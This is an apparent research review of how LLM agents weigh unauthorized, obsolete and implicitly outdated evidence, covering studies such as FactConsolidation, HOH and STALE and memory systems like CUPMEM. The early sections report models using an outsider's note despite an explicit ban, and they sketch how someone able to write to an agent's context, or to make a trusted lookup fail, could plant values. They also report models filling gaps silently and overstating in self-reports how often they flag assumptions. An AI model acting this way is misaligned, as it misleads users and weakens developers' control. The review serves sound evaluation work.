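Scores for all four models show that an unauthorized statement has far more influence when nothing else in the context supplies the value. When the fact was missing from the context, an untrusted note containing it raised the correct answer's score by 44.6 on average, compared with 45.8 for a trusted source. In the label experiment, where the current fact was already present, an untrusted supporting statement barely changed the average score. The sources are worded differently in the two experiments, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

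Liao and colleagues then added the application's rule on sources to the prompts for Qwen3-4B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The prompts explicitly banned using evidence from excluded sources, even if it supported a plausible value. The average gain from an untrusted note fell from 45.3 to 45.1. As a share of the gain from a trusted source, it fell from 97.3% to 94.5%.

This check covers only scores, so the ban may still have changed some actions. But the result is discouraging compared with the label experiment, where a written rule cut errors from untrusted competing statements by about a third. In that experiment, a model that discounted the note still had the correct value from a trusted source. When the note is the only source, following the ban means leaving the value out, and the scores show little sign that the models were close to doing that.

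### Fault or good sense?

Using the note breaks the application's rule that outsiders may not decide the action. But it looks sensible given the results, since errors fell from 58.7% to 7.7%. A person who found the company directory down might well take Alice's address from a forwarded message too.

Judging this behavior by its results is difficult because the researchers made every one of these notes correct, with each containing the statement they had just removed. An agent in use may receive a wrong note, and it can't check the note against the context if nothing else there gives the value. In the baggage task, Qwen3-4B did the same thing with a wrong value, taking the number from the old preference because that was what remained. Anyone who can write to the agent's context could exploit this, particularly if they can also make the trusted lookup fail.

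OpenAI's published rule on authority covers instructions rather than facts, so it does not settle this question. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is more relevant. It calls for agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. By that standard, an agent could reasonably take a seat preference from an old note, but it should check before sending a contract to an address it found there. The peanut allergy example in the newest edition of the Model Spec is consistent with this approach.

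An agent can also use a doubtful value and tell the user where it came from. The 96.9% figure is worrying because the tool call in the audit has no place for such a note, so a user who sees only the call usually cannot tell whether an address came from the directory or from a stranger.

Newer models differ in how openly they handle missing information. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. When information was missing, most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google models often filled the gap without asking or saying so. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller who depends on public transport books a room based on an itinerary and later discovers that it assumes a car.

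Models' self-reports are a poor guide to their behaviour in these tasks. In a questionnaire about their typical behaviour, 14 of the models chose "proceeds with flagged assumptions" 62.1% of the time, but they did this in 35.5% of cases in the tasks. The study does not test evidence from unauthorized sources, so it cannot show whether a model that usually states its assumptions would also disclose that it took a recipient from an outside note.

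Using the note can be sensible if the developer hasn't banned it and either the stakes are low or the agent says what it did. A ban mostly removes that justification, because the developer has already decided that a missing value is better than an unauthorized one, and may know things about the sources that the model does not.

### How the audit measures evidence in combination

The baggage task also shows why deleting one statement at a time from the full context can be misleading. As long as the user's authorization is present, deleting the old preference changes nothing in the action. To find such hidden dependence, Liao and colleagues scored the correct answer under every possible selection of the eight pieces of evidence, which makes 256 contexts per target. They then used a formula from cooperative game theory, named after the economist John Harsanyi, to divide the score among single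 pieces and combinations:

I(B) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |Z|) v(Z), summed over every set Z contained in B

Here B is a set of pieces of evidence, |B| is its size, and v(Z) is the correct answer's score when the context contains only the pieces in Z. The result, I(B), is the part of the score that appears only when all the pieces in B are present. For two pieces, it is the score with both, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither.

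Take the email to Alice, with invented scores for her current address:

| Evidence in the context | Score of the correct address |
|---|---|
| Neither piece | −6 |
| Directory entry only | 3 |
| Old address only | −10 |
| Both | 1 |

The directory entry alone raises the score from −6 to 3, an effect of 9. The old address alone lowers it from −6 to −10, an effect of −4. Their interaction is 1 − 3 − (−10) + (−6) = 2. The starting score and these three effects add up to the score with both pieces, −6 + 9 − 4 + 2 = 1. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) calls this property efficiency, and it holds for any number of pieces.

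*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) states a general rule that also gives the 2. The interaction equals the effect of one piece of evidence when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. The old address lowers the score by 4 without the directory entry and by 2 with it, so the interaction is −2 − (−4) = 2. It is positive because the directory entry reduces the harm from the old address, which still lowers the score. The sign of an interaction therefore does not show whether a piece of evidence is good or bad for the agent.

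Liao and colleagues adapted this approach from *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which examined whether language models' legal judgments depended on unreliable combinations of facts. An auditor can often sort the facts of a legal case into relevant, irrelevant and forbidden, but an agent's evidence needs a separate label for each target.

### The expired store credit

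These are the three strongest interactions that involve Invalid evidence in the audit's store-credit task, where CR-4248 is the active credit and CR-1248 the expired one:

| Combination | Interaction |
|---|---|
| Active credit, expired credit and failed attempt | +39.4 |
| Active credit and failed attempt | −37.9 |
| Expired credit and failed attempt | −36.4 |

Overlap between pieces of evidence can produce numbers like the −37.9, even if the failed attempt does not damage the trusted lookup. Suppose the score is 0 with no evidence and 38 with one or more of the three pieces. Each piece alone then adds 38. Each pair has an interaction of 38 − 38 − 38 + 0 = −38, which cancels the double counting, and the three together have an interaction of +38, which brings the total back to 38.

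The published values are close to this pattern, as are those from another of the audit's cases. In that case, a trusted record gives order R-7020, a neighbouring customer's record gives R-8120, and the interactions for the corresponding combinations are +48.9, −49.0 and −49.2.

Overlap between the credit numbers is a plausible explanation. CR-1248 is the wrong credit, but it shows the model that a credit number consists of "CR" and four digits, which could make CR-4248 much more likely than it would be with no evidence. Liao and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and three coefficients cannot confirm it. They caution that the size of an interaction measures how much a piece of evidence is involved in the score, not how much harm it does.

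### Why the interactions are not evidence about authority

To summarize the results, the researchers took the 50 strongest interactions of up to three pieces for each target, ignored their signs, and credited Invalid evidence with its share of each one. For example, two of the three pieces in the store-credit combination are Invalid, so two-thirds of the 39.4 counts toward Invalid evidence. Invalid evidence would receive some share even if the labels meant nothing, because each target has a certain number of Invalid pieces. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels 500 times and subtracted the average share under shuffled labels to get the excess.

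The researchers calculated the interactions between pieces of evidence in three ways. The Harsanyi version starts from a context with no task evidence. The Shapley version averages each interaction over all possible selections of the other evidence. The full-context version starts from the complete context and measures what changes when evidence is deleted.

| Other evidence present | Excess share of Invalid evidence |
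|---|---|
| None (Harsanyi) | +0.027 |
| Average over all selections (Shapley) | +0.027 |
| All of it (full context) | −0.004 |

An excess of 0.027 is small. When the researchers pooled all targets, Invalid evidence had 15.9% of the interaction strength, against 12.9% with shuffled labels. However, the Shapley excess was positive in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Liao and colleagues also used a Shapley share to predict which of the 12,120 comparisons would show different actions in the mixed and clean contexts. It reached 0.813, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A simpler predictor, the absolute size of the score effect, reached 0.849. Combining the two raised this only to 0.868, a modest gain for an analysis that needed 1,382,400 scores.

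The excess disappears in the full context, so it cannot be used to measure how much unauthorized evidence influences an agent that has all its trusted facts. This does not conflict with the label experiment, in which untrusted competing statements lowered scores in a complete context. The excess measures whether Invalid evidence has more than its expected share of the interactions, and such evidence can influence the agent without exceeding that share.

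Further controls examined the cause of the excess. The researchers matched each Invalid piece with a piece that was not Invalid and compared how much interaction strength involved each. They counted an interaction in full if it included the piece, so these figures are not directly comparable with 0.027. When they matched pieces by the size of their individual effects, the figure for Invalid evidence was 0.076 higher. When the matched pieces also had to contain something concrete, such as an identifier or a policy, the difference fell to 0.009. In the strictest version, the matched piece had to compete for the same role or argument where possible, and the figure for Invalid evidence was 0.018 lower (0.028 lower for tools and 0.013 lower for arguments).

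This reversal rules out lack of authority as the explanation for the excess. Invalid evidence by definition proposes a rival value, and such evidence seems to be heavily involved in interactions whether or not its source is allowed to decide. To find out whether a model responds to authority itself, researchers have to change a statement's source without changing its content, as the label experiment does.

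## An obsolete statement placed beside its correction

Liao and colleagues' audit groups expired records, outsiders' notes and neighbouring customers' data together as competing evidence, so its averages do not show how much of the trouble comes from outdated evidence. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested only obsolete statements. In their experiments, the context also contains the correction, and the prompt includes instructions for recognizing it.

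### Numbered facts

The test uses FactConsolidation, a task that consists of a long list of numbered facts and questions about them. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced the task as part of MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark for agents' memory. The facts are numbered in chronological order, so when two conflict, the higher-numbered one is current.

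One statement correctly gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. A later one gives Thomas Kyd, an English dramatist who died almost two centuries before the play was written. Under the rule, the right answer is Kyd.

In their prompt, Poikarayil and colleagues tell the model to use only the numbered statements, even where they contradict ordinary knowledge, and to treat higher-numbered statements as replacements for lower-numbered ones. Their main experiments use a list of 455 statements and 100 questions. The list contains one older, conflicting statement for 74 of the questions and none for the other 26.

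### Swapping one statement

For each of the 74 questions, the researchers built two contexts of four statements. One has the current statement and three unrelated statements that share no content words with the question. The other replaces one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one. Everything else stays the same, and the lengths of the two contexts match to within about a token on average.

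| Model | Correct, without the obsolete statement | Correct, with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B lost 41 questions and Qwen3-14B lost nine, and neither gained any. The scoring software classed all 50 lost answers as stale. For example, both models named Thomas Kyd in the first context and Beaumarchais in the second.

The researchers developed their prompt on the same 74 questions, which may have helped the models reach 100%. But they used the same prompt for both contexts, so this does not explain the difference. They also ran Qwen3-14B with reasoning mode off, and the model might do better with reasoning on.

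The scoring is slightly lenient because it accepts any answer that contains the correct words. When asked who wrote *Our Mutual Friend*, Qwen2.5-7B named the current value, Charles Darwin, but added that this was incorrect and that Charles Dickens had replaced him. The software counted this answer as correct. Stricter scoring changes each of Qwen2.5-7B's two results by about one point, to 98.6% and 43.2%.

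### Retrieving more text

Agents usually receive whatever statements retrieval finds, rather than four hand-picked ones. Poikarayil and colleagues used BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question, and gave Qwen2.5-7B as many of the top statements as fit within a token limit. They then repeated the test at the smallest and largest limits with a list of 2,310 statements and another 100 questions.

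| List | Token limit | Statements (average) | Correct, all questions | Correct, older version exists | Correct, no older version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 455 statements | 64 | 4 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 455 statements | 128 | 9 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 455 statements | 256 | 17 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 455 statements | 512 | 34 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |
| 2,310 statements | 64 | 4 | 69% | 55.6% | 91.9% |
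| 2,310 statements | 512 | 33 | 58% | 34.9% | 97.3% |

The context included the newest statement for every question at every size. The shorter list already included the obsolete statement for all 74 questions that had one. The larger contexts therefore only added other statements, and the model became worse at choosing between the same two versions.

On the shorter list, some of the decline has another cause. Of the 14 questions the model answered correctly only at 64 tokens, it answered four with "UNKNOWN" at 512 tokens instead of giving an old value. On the longer list, the model lost 18 correct answers at the larger size, giving the obsolete value in every case, and gained seven. Accuracy also doesn't fall steadily as the context grows. Qwen2.5-7B answered 37% correctly with all 455 statements in its context, about 7,000 tokens, which is better than with 512 tokens.

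Comparing two numbers does not require a language model. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), Reddy and Challaram report that having software pick the highest number raised accuracy on this task by 10.8 points.

### Old but true, new but false

These results are seriously flawed as evidence about age because the obsolete statements are the true ones. Hu and colleagues built the list from pairs in an existing dataset, each a true fact and a rewritten version that contradicts it, and always put the rewritten version second. The capital of Australia changes from Canberra to Oderzo, the official language of Japan becomes Swedish, and Narendra Modi becomes an Australian citizen. *MindMemOS* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, notes that the benchmark counts the latest statement as the truth even when that conflicts with real-world knowledge.

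A model that answers "Canberra" may be relying on the old statement, on what it learned in training, or on both. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that models are susceptible to these particular competitors, without claiming that age alone produces the effect.

The paper's appendix contains good evidence that what a model learned in training affects its answers. An earlier version of the prompt encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. With this prompt and only the current statement in the context, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 46 of the 74 questions whose current value replaces an older one. It answered 25 of the other 26 questions correctly. The contexts contained no obsolete statements, so the age of a statement cannot explain the difference. The likely reason is that the 74 current values contradict what the model had learned. When the context contained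 no statements, the model gave the current value for none of those 74 questions and for 19 of the other 26.

Even in the final test, Qwen2.5-7B drew on knowledge from its training. When the context said that the capital of France was Harare and did not mention Paris, the model answered Harare, said that this was a false replacement, and added Paris.

But training alone did not cause the errors in the final test. Without the obsolete statement, Qwen2.5-7B gave the false current value for all 74 questions, apart from that addition about Paris. The errors came from adding the obsolete statement. One explanation that fits both results is that the obsolete statement and the model's training each raise the log-odds of "Beaumarchais", and that only the two together are often enough to overcome the correction.

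To separate age from prior knowledge, researchers would have to vary which value the model already knows:

| Older value | Newer value | Value that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | Older (as in FactConsolidation) |
| False | True | Newer |
| Invented | Invented | Neither |

If obsolete statements did as much damage in the last two rows as in the first, prior knowledge could not be the main cause. If the damage disappeared, the test would mostly have measured the models' reluctance to accept false statements. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest both changes, reversing the order and using unfamiliar names, but have tested neither. Other studies cover parts of the table.

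### How much training counts by itself

Models seldom repeat an outdated fact from memory when the context contains only newer information. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) uses 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as the baseball player Juan Soto's move to the New York Mets. Each model received a short passage with the new fact and an instruction to judge critically whether to answer from the passage or from memory. Training data for all but one of the models ended before 2025.

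The six reasoning models in the main comparison gave the new answer at rates ranging from 51.5% for GPT-OSS-20B to 83.2% for a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In just 5% to 19% of cases, they repeated the answer they had given when shown no passage. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the six, did this most often, which suggests that a stronger model may be harder to correct.

But accepting the passage is often the wrong choice. Wallat and colleagues also paired facts that do not change, such as birthplaces, with false passages. The models gave the false answer between 58% and 94% of the time. They readily accepted new information but did not distinguish well between facts that could have changed and facts that could not.

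Telling the models to consider whether a fact changes over time had a limited effect. GPT-OSS-120B reasoned this way in about 60% of its answers on changed facts, up from 20%, and its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 74.5%. The instruction did not help any of the models on stable facts paired with false passages.

These results make it unlikely that training alone explains the 44.6%. But Wallat and colleagues gave each model only one passage, so they did not test what happens when an old passage agrees with the model's outdated memory. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that a system combining a model's knowledge with a database of facts did sometimes use the model's outdated memory instead of the current entry.

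### Facts that really changed

In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 to find facts that had changed, then tested models on 10,000 questions with both the old and new passages. Each passage carried the date it was last modified. The prompt included the current date and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

Their results allow a comparison much like Poikarayil and colleagues' swap. In one condition, the current passage appears with a passage on a similar subject that does not answer the question. In another, it appears with an outdated passage:

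| Model | Correct, with a distracting passage | Correct, with an outdated passage | Wrong, with a distracting passage | Wrong, with an outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.2% | 83.0% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 68.1% | 4.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 55.6% | 3.5% | 21.7% |

In the remaining cases, the model said it was unsure. Outdated passages did far more harm than distracting ones, even though the new values here were true and plausible, so the effect in FactConsolidation cannot be due only to models rejecting implausible claims, such as that the capital of France is Harare.

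The loss of accuracy seems larger when the corrections are absurd. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, including on contexts with four items. In HOH, the model answered 76.2% correctly with the current passage and three distracting ones. Replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one lowered accuracy by about 15 to 35 points, depending on the order of the passages, while a similar replacement in FactConsolidation lowered it by 55 points. The studies use different texts and scoring, so the gap only roughly indicates how much false corrections add to the loss.

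Passage order strongly affected accuracy in HOH. With only the old and new passages in the context, Qwen2.5-7B answered 42.1% correctly when the newer one came first and 70.0% when it came last. The Llama models did better with the newer passage first. Llama-3.1-70B scored 90.1% in that order and 75.1% in the reverse. Always putting the newest record last would therefore help Qwen2.5-7B and hurt the two Llama models. FactConsolidation also puts the newer information last, so position is less likely to explain Qwen2.5-7B's 44.6% there.

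HOH also does not fully separate the effect of a statement's age from the effect of the models' training, because the changes date from 2024 and the models had probably learned more of the old values than the new ones.

### Facts the model has never seen

Invented names remove the influence of training. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) inserted three contradictory statements into Wikipedia text of up to 5,000 words. In one example, the statements gave three different capitals, Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith, for a fictional country called Xaltruvia. Nothing indicated which statement was current, so no answer was correct, and the researchers measured what determined the model's choice.

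Repetition had the most consistent effect. In the study's reference layout, repeating a statement five times multiplied the odds that a model would choose it by 2.3 for Llama-3.3-70B and by 63 for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of position depended on the model. Qwen2.5-32B favoured later statements and Llama-3.3-70B earlier ones. The detailed results show no general bias toward recent statements, although the paper's abstract mentions one. The spelling of a name also made a difference.

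This matters for stale evidence because an agent's records may repeat an old value many times and its replacement only once. If nothing marks the newer statement as a replacement, these models do not reliably choose it. The eight open models and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, also rarely pointed out the contradiction. They named a single answer 82.6% of the time, a failure that Kurfalı (2026) calls "conflict blindness". In a trial with 50 documents, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently identified the conflict and usually declined to choose an answer.

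Unlike Kurfalı and Östling's study, *When Context Changes* (2026) tested whether models follow the rule that newer statements replace older ones. It used texts that assign new values to variables. If a text sets x to 5 and later to 8, then x is 8, and nothing a model learned in training favours 5. Of the models' 333 wrong answers, 331 gave an old value of the right variable.

Obsolete values can therefore cause errors even when prior knowledge plays no part, but the larger models in this test made such errors only after many updates. GPT-4o and models with around 70 billion parameters made mistakes after 64 updates, though they answered every prompt of the same length correctly when no value had been replaced. In all seven of its errors in that test, GPT-4o gave one of the two values just before the current one. A single correction, as in FactConsolidation, is a much easier case.

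An agent that needs Alice's email address is in a similar position, since its training data almost certainly contains nothing about her. The 44.6% from FactConsolidation would be a poor estimate of how often the agent would use her old address. That figure may be a better estimate for public facts, such as who runs a company, where an old document can match what the model learned in training.

### Stronger models

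Accuracy on FactConsolidation depends heavily on the model. Hu and colleagues found that, with the whole of the shorter list in context, GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 100%, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-7B in a run by Poikarayil and colleagues. On a list about five times as long, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 88% and o4-mini's to 61%. GPT-5-mini reached 78% on the longest list, of about 262,000 tokens. It scored 28% on questions that require combining several facts, such as where a certain person's spouse died, which was the best result of any system in the main comparison.

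Results from the second half of 2026 suggest real but incomplete progress. In *MemTxn*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on FactConsolidation with ordinary retrieval. By their measure, it gave stale answers 22.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are not directly comparable with the results of the swap, because they include questions that combine several facts and the retrieval program may sometimes have missed the correction. In *When Context Changes*, GPT-4o gave old values on 32 of 36 prompts after 256 updates, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly, but frontier models still returned old values when the updates had a more complex structure.

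FactConsolidation also makes corrections easy to recognize, because the old and new statements describe the same relation in similar words. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that models often repeated an outdated fact even when its correction was in the same context. Whether they used the correction depended heavily on whether its wording named the question it affected.

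## News that makes an old memory false without saying so

In FactConsolidation, each correction repeats the old statement with a new value, so simple software can match the two and keep the later one. News in ordinary conversation seldom repeats the statement it changes. Suppose the user mentions that Alice has just finished her first week at a new company. Her old work email address has probably stopped working, but the user didn't mention email. An agent that has stored the address must infer from the news that it is probably out of date.

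*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark built from 400 scenarios of this kind. It tests whether a model detects that an old statement no longer holds, and whether it then behaves accordingly.

### Implicit conflicts

Chao and colleagues call such a case an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. The new statement, combined with general knowledge, must rule out something that an earlier statement supported, and no statement since the earlier one may negate it, correct it or mark it as out of date. If the user says "I no longer live in Seattle", the conflict is explicit.

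In a same-attribute conflict (type I in the paper), both statements concern the same fact about the user. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a propagated conflict (type II), a change in one fact undermines a different one. For example, a user asks for gear for a daily bike ride to work, and months later asks how to recover from a leg broken playing basketball.

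A memory system that files statements by subject might detect two home cities recorded for one person. The broken leg is harder to catch because one statement is about transport and the other about health, and only general knowledge connects them. Dates don't help much either, because the cycling statement is still the newest one about commuting, and a rule to keep the latest record would retain it.

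### Three questions about each scenario

Language models wrote the pairs of statements from a list of 104 attributes, such as home city, debt and bedtime, and the researchers reviewed and edited the statements. Each statement appears in its own short conversation, and the two conversations are part of a history of 50, averaging about 152,000 tokens. The other 48 come from an existing dataset, and the researchers left out any that might contradict or add to the two statements.

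Each scenario has three questions, which makes 1,200 in all. For a cyclist with a leg in a cast, they look like this:

| Question | Example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognizing that this may have changed |
| False premise | The user enjoys cycling to work, so which scenic route could they take tomorrow? | Rejecting the premise or acknowledging the injury |
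| Open request | I have to be at the office tomorrow. What is the best way to get there? | Suggesting something other than cycling |

The paper calls these state resolution, premise resistance and implicit policy adaptation. The model answers each question separately, with the history in its context, so its answer to one cannot help with another. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, grades the answers.

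### What the models noticed and what they did

| Model | Overall | Direct: same attribute | Direct: propagated | False premise: same attribute | False premise: propagated | Open: same attribute | Open: propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3% | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3% | 50.5% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 36.5% |
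| GPT-5.4 | 15.7% | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7% | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best by a wide margin. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% here, although it answered correctly every time when Zhang and colleagues gave it a verified record. The Claude Opus 4.6 result appears on the researchers' code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, but not in the paper.

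All five models did worst on questions with a false premise. Each model answered all three questions about every scenario, so the scores also show the minimum share of scenarios in which a model passed one question but failed another. In at least 62% of the same-attribute scenarios, Gemini recognized the change when asked directly but accepted the old fact when the question assumed it. In at least 21%, it recognized the change but failed to use it in the open request.

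Chao and colleagues conclude that a model that recognizes an outdated memory may still fail to apply the new state. That describes Gemini and Qwen3.5-27B well, but the others less well. GPT-5.4 failed 65% of the direct questions even in same-attribute scenarios, so many of its failures began with not recognizing that the memory was outdated. In propagated scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better on open requests than on direct questions, so a model can evidently use news without being able to say which old fact it replaced.

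The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. A direct question names the old fact, which points the model toward the old conversation, while an open request mentions neither statement. The researchers found some support for this in the attention weights of two Qwen3.5 models, which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. While processing the new conversation, the models attended to the old one hardly more than to an unrelated conversation beside it. While processing the question, they clearly attended to both, and correct answers to open requests were associated with relatively more attention to the new one. If the models weigh the two statements against each other only when they process the question, its wording can easily change which one they use. This evidence is only correlational and comes from at most 20 examples per group.

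A user with a broken leg is unlikely to ask for a cycling route, but a scheduled task or a colleague who missed the news might. Accepting the outdated assumption in such a request may be the most serious of the three failures for an agent. The person making a request usually has the authority to decide what happens, so the agent has some reason to accept their assumptions.

### Are the right answers right?

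One of the paper's propagated conflicts is open to dispute. A user says they have got used to the pace of life in Portland, and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. Chao and colleagues infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user may just be on holiday in Arizona. The scorpion is a clue to where the user is, but it doesn't rule out living in Portland the way a broken leg rules out cycling.

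The method partly explains clues like this. The researchers generated propagated conflicts by telling a language model to write like a mystery novelist who plants innocuous clues in casual dialogue. They also removed other conversations that might have supported the clue. Someone who had moved to the desert would probably mention it more than once, so a real history would often make the inference easier. Reviewers rejected conflicts that rested on loose associations, yet the paper uses the scorpion to illustrate propagated conflicts.

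The marking rules reduce this problem for direct questions, because an answer passes if it acknowledges that the old fact may no longer hold. They are stricter for open requests, where vague answers fail. No rule covers a response that asks where the user lives now, which might be the best response when a user mentions a scorpion.

To check the automatic marking, the researchers marked 240 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 by hand. They agreed with the marking model on 95.8% of them. The model passed only 2 of the 133 answers that people judged incorrect, so it hardly inflated the scores. But on open requests, it failed 7 of the 42 answers that people accepted.

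That error could account for much of the gap between recognizing and acting. If the marking model wrongly failed a sixth of Gemini's good answers to open requests in same-attribute scenarios, the true score would be about 85% instead of 71%, not far below the 92% for direct questions. The sample is too small to correct the score with confidence. Marking errors of this size could not explain the 30% score on false premises, so that finding is more secure.

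Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the questions, and a model from the same family marked the answers. Its marks agreed with human marks about equally often for Gemini and GPT-5.4, so there is no sign of favouritism in the marking. This check does not show whether the questions were easier for Gemini because it wrote them.

### Long histories or hard inferences

The full histories were too long for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, so the researchers removed unrelated conversations and always kept the two relevant ones. This should have made the task easier, if anything, but the models scored only 8.7% and 2.6%, respectively.

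Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, gave GPT-5.4-mini only the conversations relevant to each scenario, and it still scored just 28.3%. Length may well add to the difficulty, but it cannot be the main cause for that model.

Small models do much better when the current value is stated outright. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested Qwen3 models on choices such as which of three rooms to book. A dated entry gave the current room, and an old note named another. The models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters almost never chose the old room. That changed when the researchers made the old note look newer than the current entry, and in the hardest version Qwen3-8B followed the old note every time. The prompts were short and the choices simple, so the comparison with STALE is rough, but it suggests that much of STALE's difficulty comes from having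 to infer the current state.

### Inside one memory system

Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini to answer. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8%. The other four did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini with the history in its context.

LightMem could have dealt with the old memory at two points. When it stored the new statement, it looked up the three most related entries. These included the old statement in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so the old memory almost always stayed in storage unchanged, beside the new one.

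Later, when a question arrived, LightMem retrieved 20 entries for the model to read:

| Question | New evidence among the 20 | Old evidence ranked first | Wrong despite new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| False premise | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Open request | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

So the system had usually retrieved the news. In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the system answered that the user had moved. But when it was asked for neighbourhood resources as if the user still lived in Seattle, the old Seattle entry ranked first and the best Austin entry tenth, and the answer began with advice for Seattle.

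The ranking cannot fully explain the errors, because the old entry came first for only a quarter of open requests, yet the answers were still mostly wrong. GPT-4o-mini probably contributed, since it had answered few open requests correctly without a memory system. The figures show that LightMem failed to retire old entries, but not how well a stronger model would have answered with the same 20.

### CUPMEM

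The researchers' own prototype, CUPMEM, makes the decision about old memories when the news arrives. It is one of several designs that mark memories as invalid before the model reads them. For the cyclist, it works roughly like this:

1. CUPMEM extracts statements about the user's current state from the new conversation and files them under fixed headings. The broken leg goes under health and mobility.
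2. It searches for older entries that the news might affect. It looks under the same heading, under other headings where a language model expects consequences, and in a limited selection from the rest of the store. A leg injury leads it to transport, where it finds the cycling commute.
3. A language model judges each entry it finds. It can keep the entry, archive it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown if the old value is no longer safe but no new one has emerged. Archived entries remain available as history.
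4. When a question arrives, CUPMEM identifies what the question presupposes and checks this against the store. It blocks presuppositions that depend on stale entries, and bases the answer on active ones.

With GPT-4o-mini, the same model that scored 8.7% by itself, CUPMEM reached 68.0%:

| Scenario | Direct question | False premise | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute | 91.0% | 78.0% | 32.0% |
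| Propagated | 89.0% | 75.0% | 43.0% |

The gain on false premises is notable because GPT-4o-mini had resisted none of them before. Open requests remained a weakness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled them much better without any memory system. One likely reason is that CUPMEM relies heavily on checking what a question presupposes, and open requests presuppose little.

The answering model also matters. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMEM with a larger Qwen model on 60 propagated scenarios from a modified version of the test. It scored 80.6% overall and 75.0% on open requests, compared with 43.0% in the original. The changes to the test make the comparison inexact, but GPT-4o-mini probably caused a good part of the weakness.

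To reach this accuracy, CUPMEM used about two million tokens per scenario in that study, around nine times as many as the simpler methods. In the original test, it cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

CUPMEM's headings also suit the benchmark rather well, since they include home location, weather, health and commuting, which all feature in the scenarios. Chao and colleagues say they drew up the headings without using the benchmark and fixed them before testing, but they acknowledge that a predefined list limits the system to certain subjects. If news affects something outside the list, CUPMEM may have no heading to store it under.

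### Assumptions that an answer never states

Answers to open requests are also hard to check. A weekend plan can suit Seattle without stating that the user lives there, so a program that checks an answer's claims one by one finds no outdated claim. Sun and He measured this by asking GPT-5.5 to find the outdated assumption in draft answers. It succeeded for 88% of direct questions and all false premises, but only 38% of open requests. Giving it examples or asking it to reason step by step reduced the last figure to 13%.

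Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also works in the opposite direction. It lists what has changed about the user, checks whether the draft fits each change, and rewrites the draft if it doesn't. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts for all 400 STALE scenarios, and GPT-5.5 marked the results:

| Question (both kinds of conflict) | Claude Sonnet 5 alone | With StateAuditor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 45.3% | 71.5% |
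| False premise | 17.0% | 71.3% |
| Open request | 56.3% | 78.0% |
| Overall | 39.5% | 73.6% |

These are among the few published STALE scores for a later model, but they understate what Sonnet 5 could do with the whole history. It worked from retrieved excerpts of about 5,700 tokens, which contained both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios. Like Claude Opus 4.6, it still did worst on false premises and better on open requests than on direct questions.

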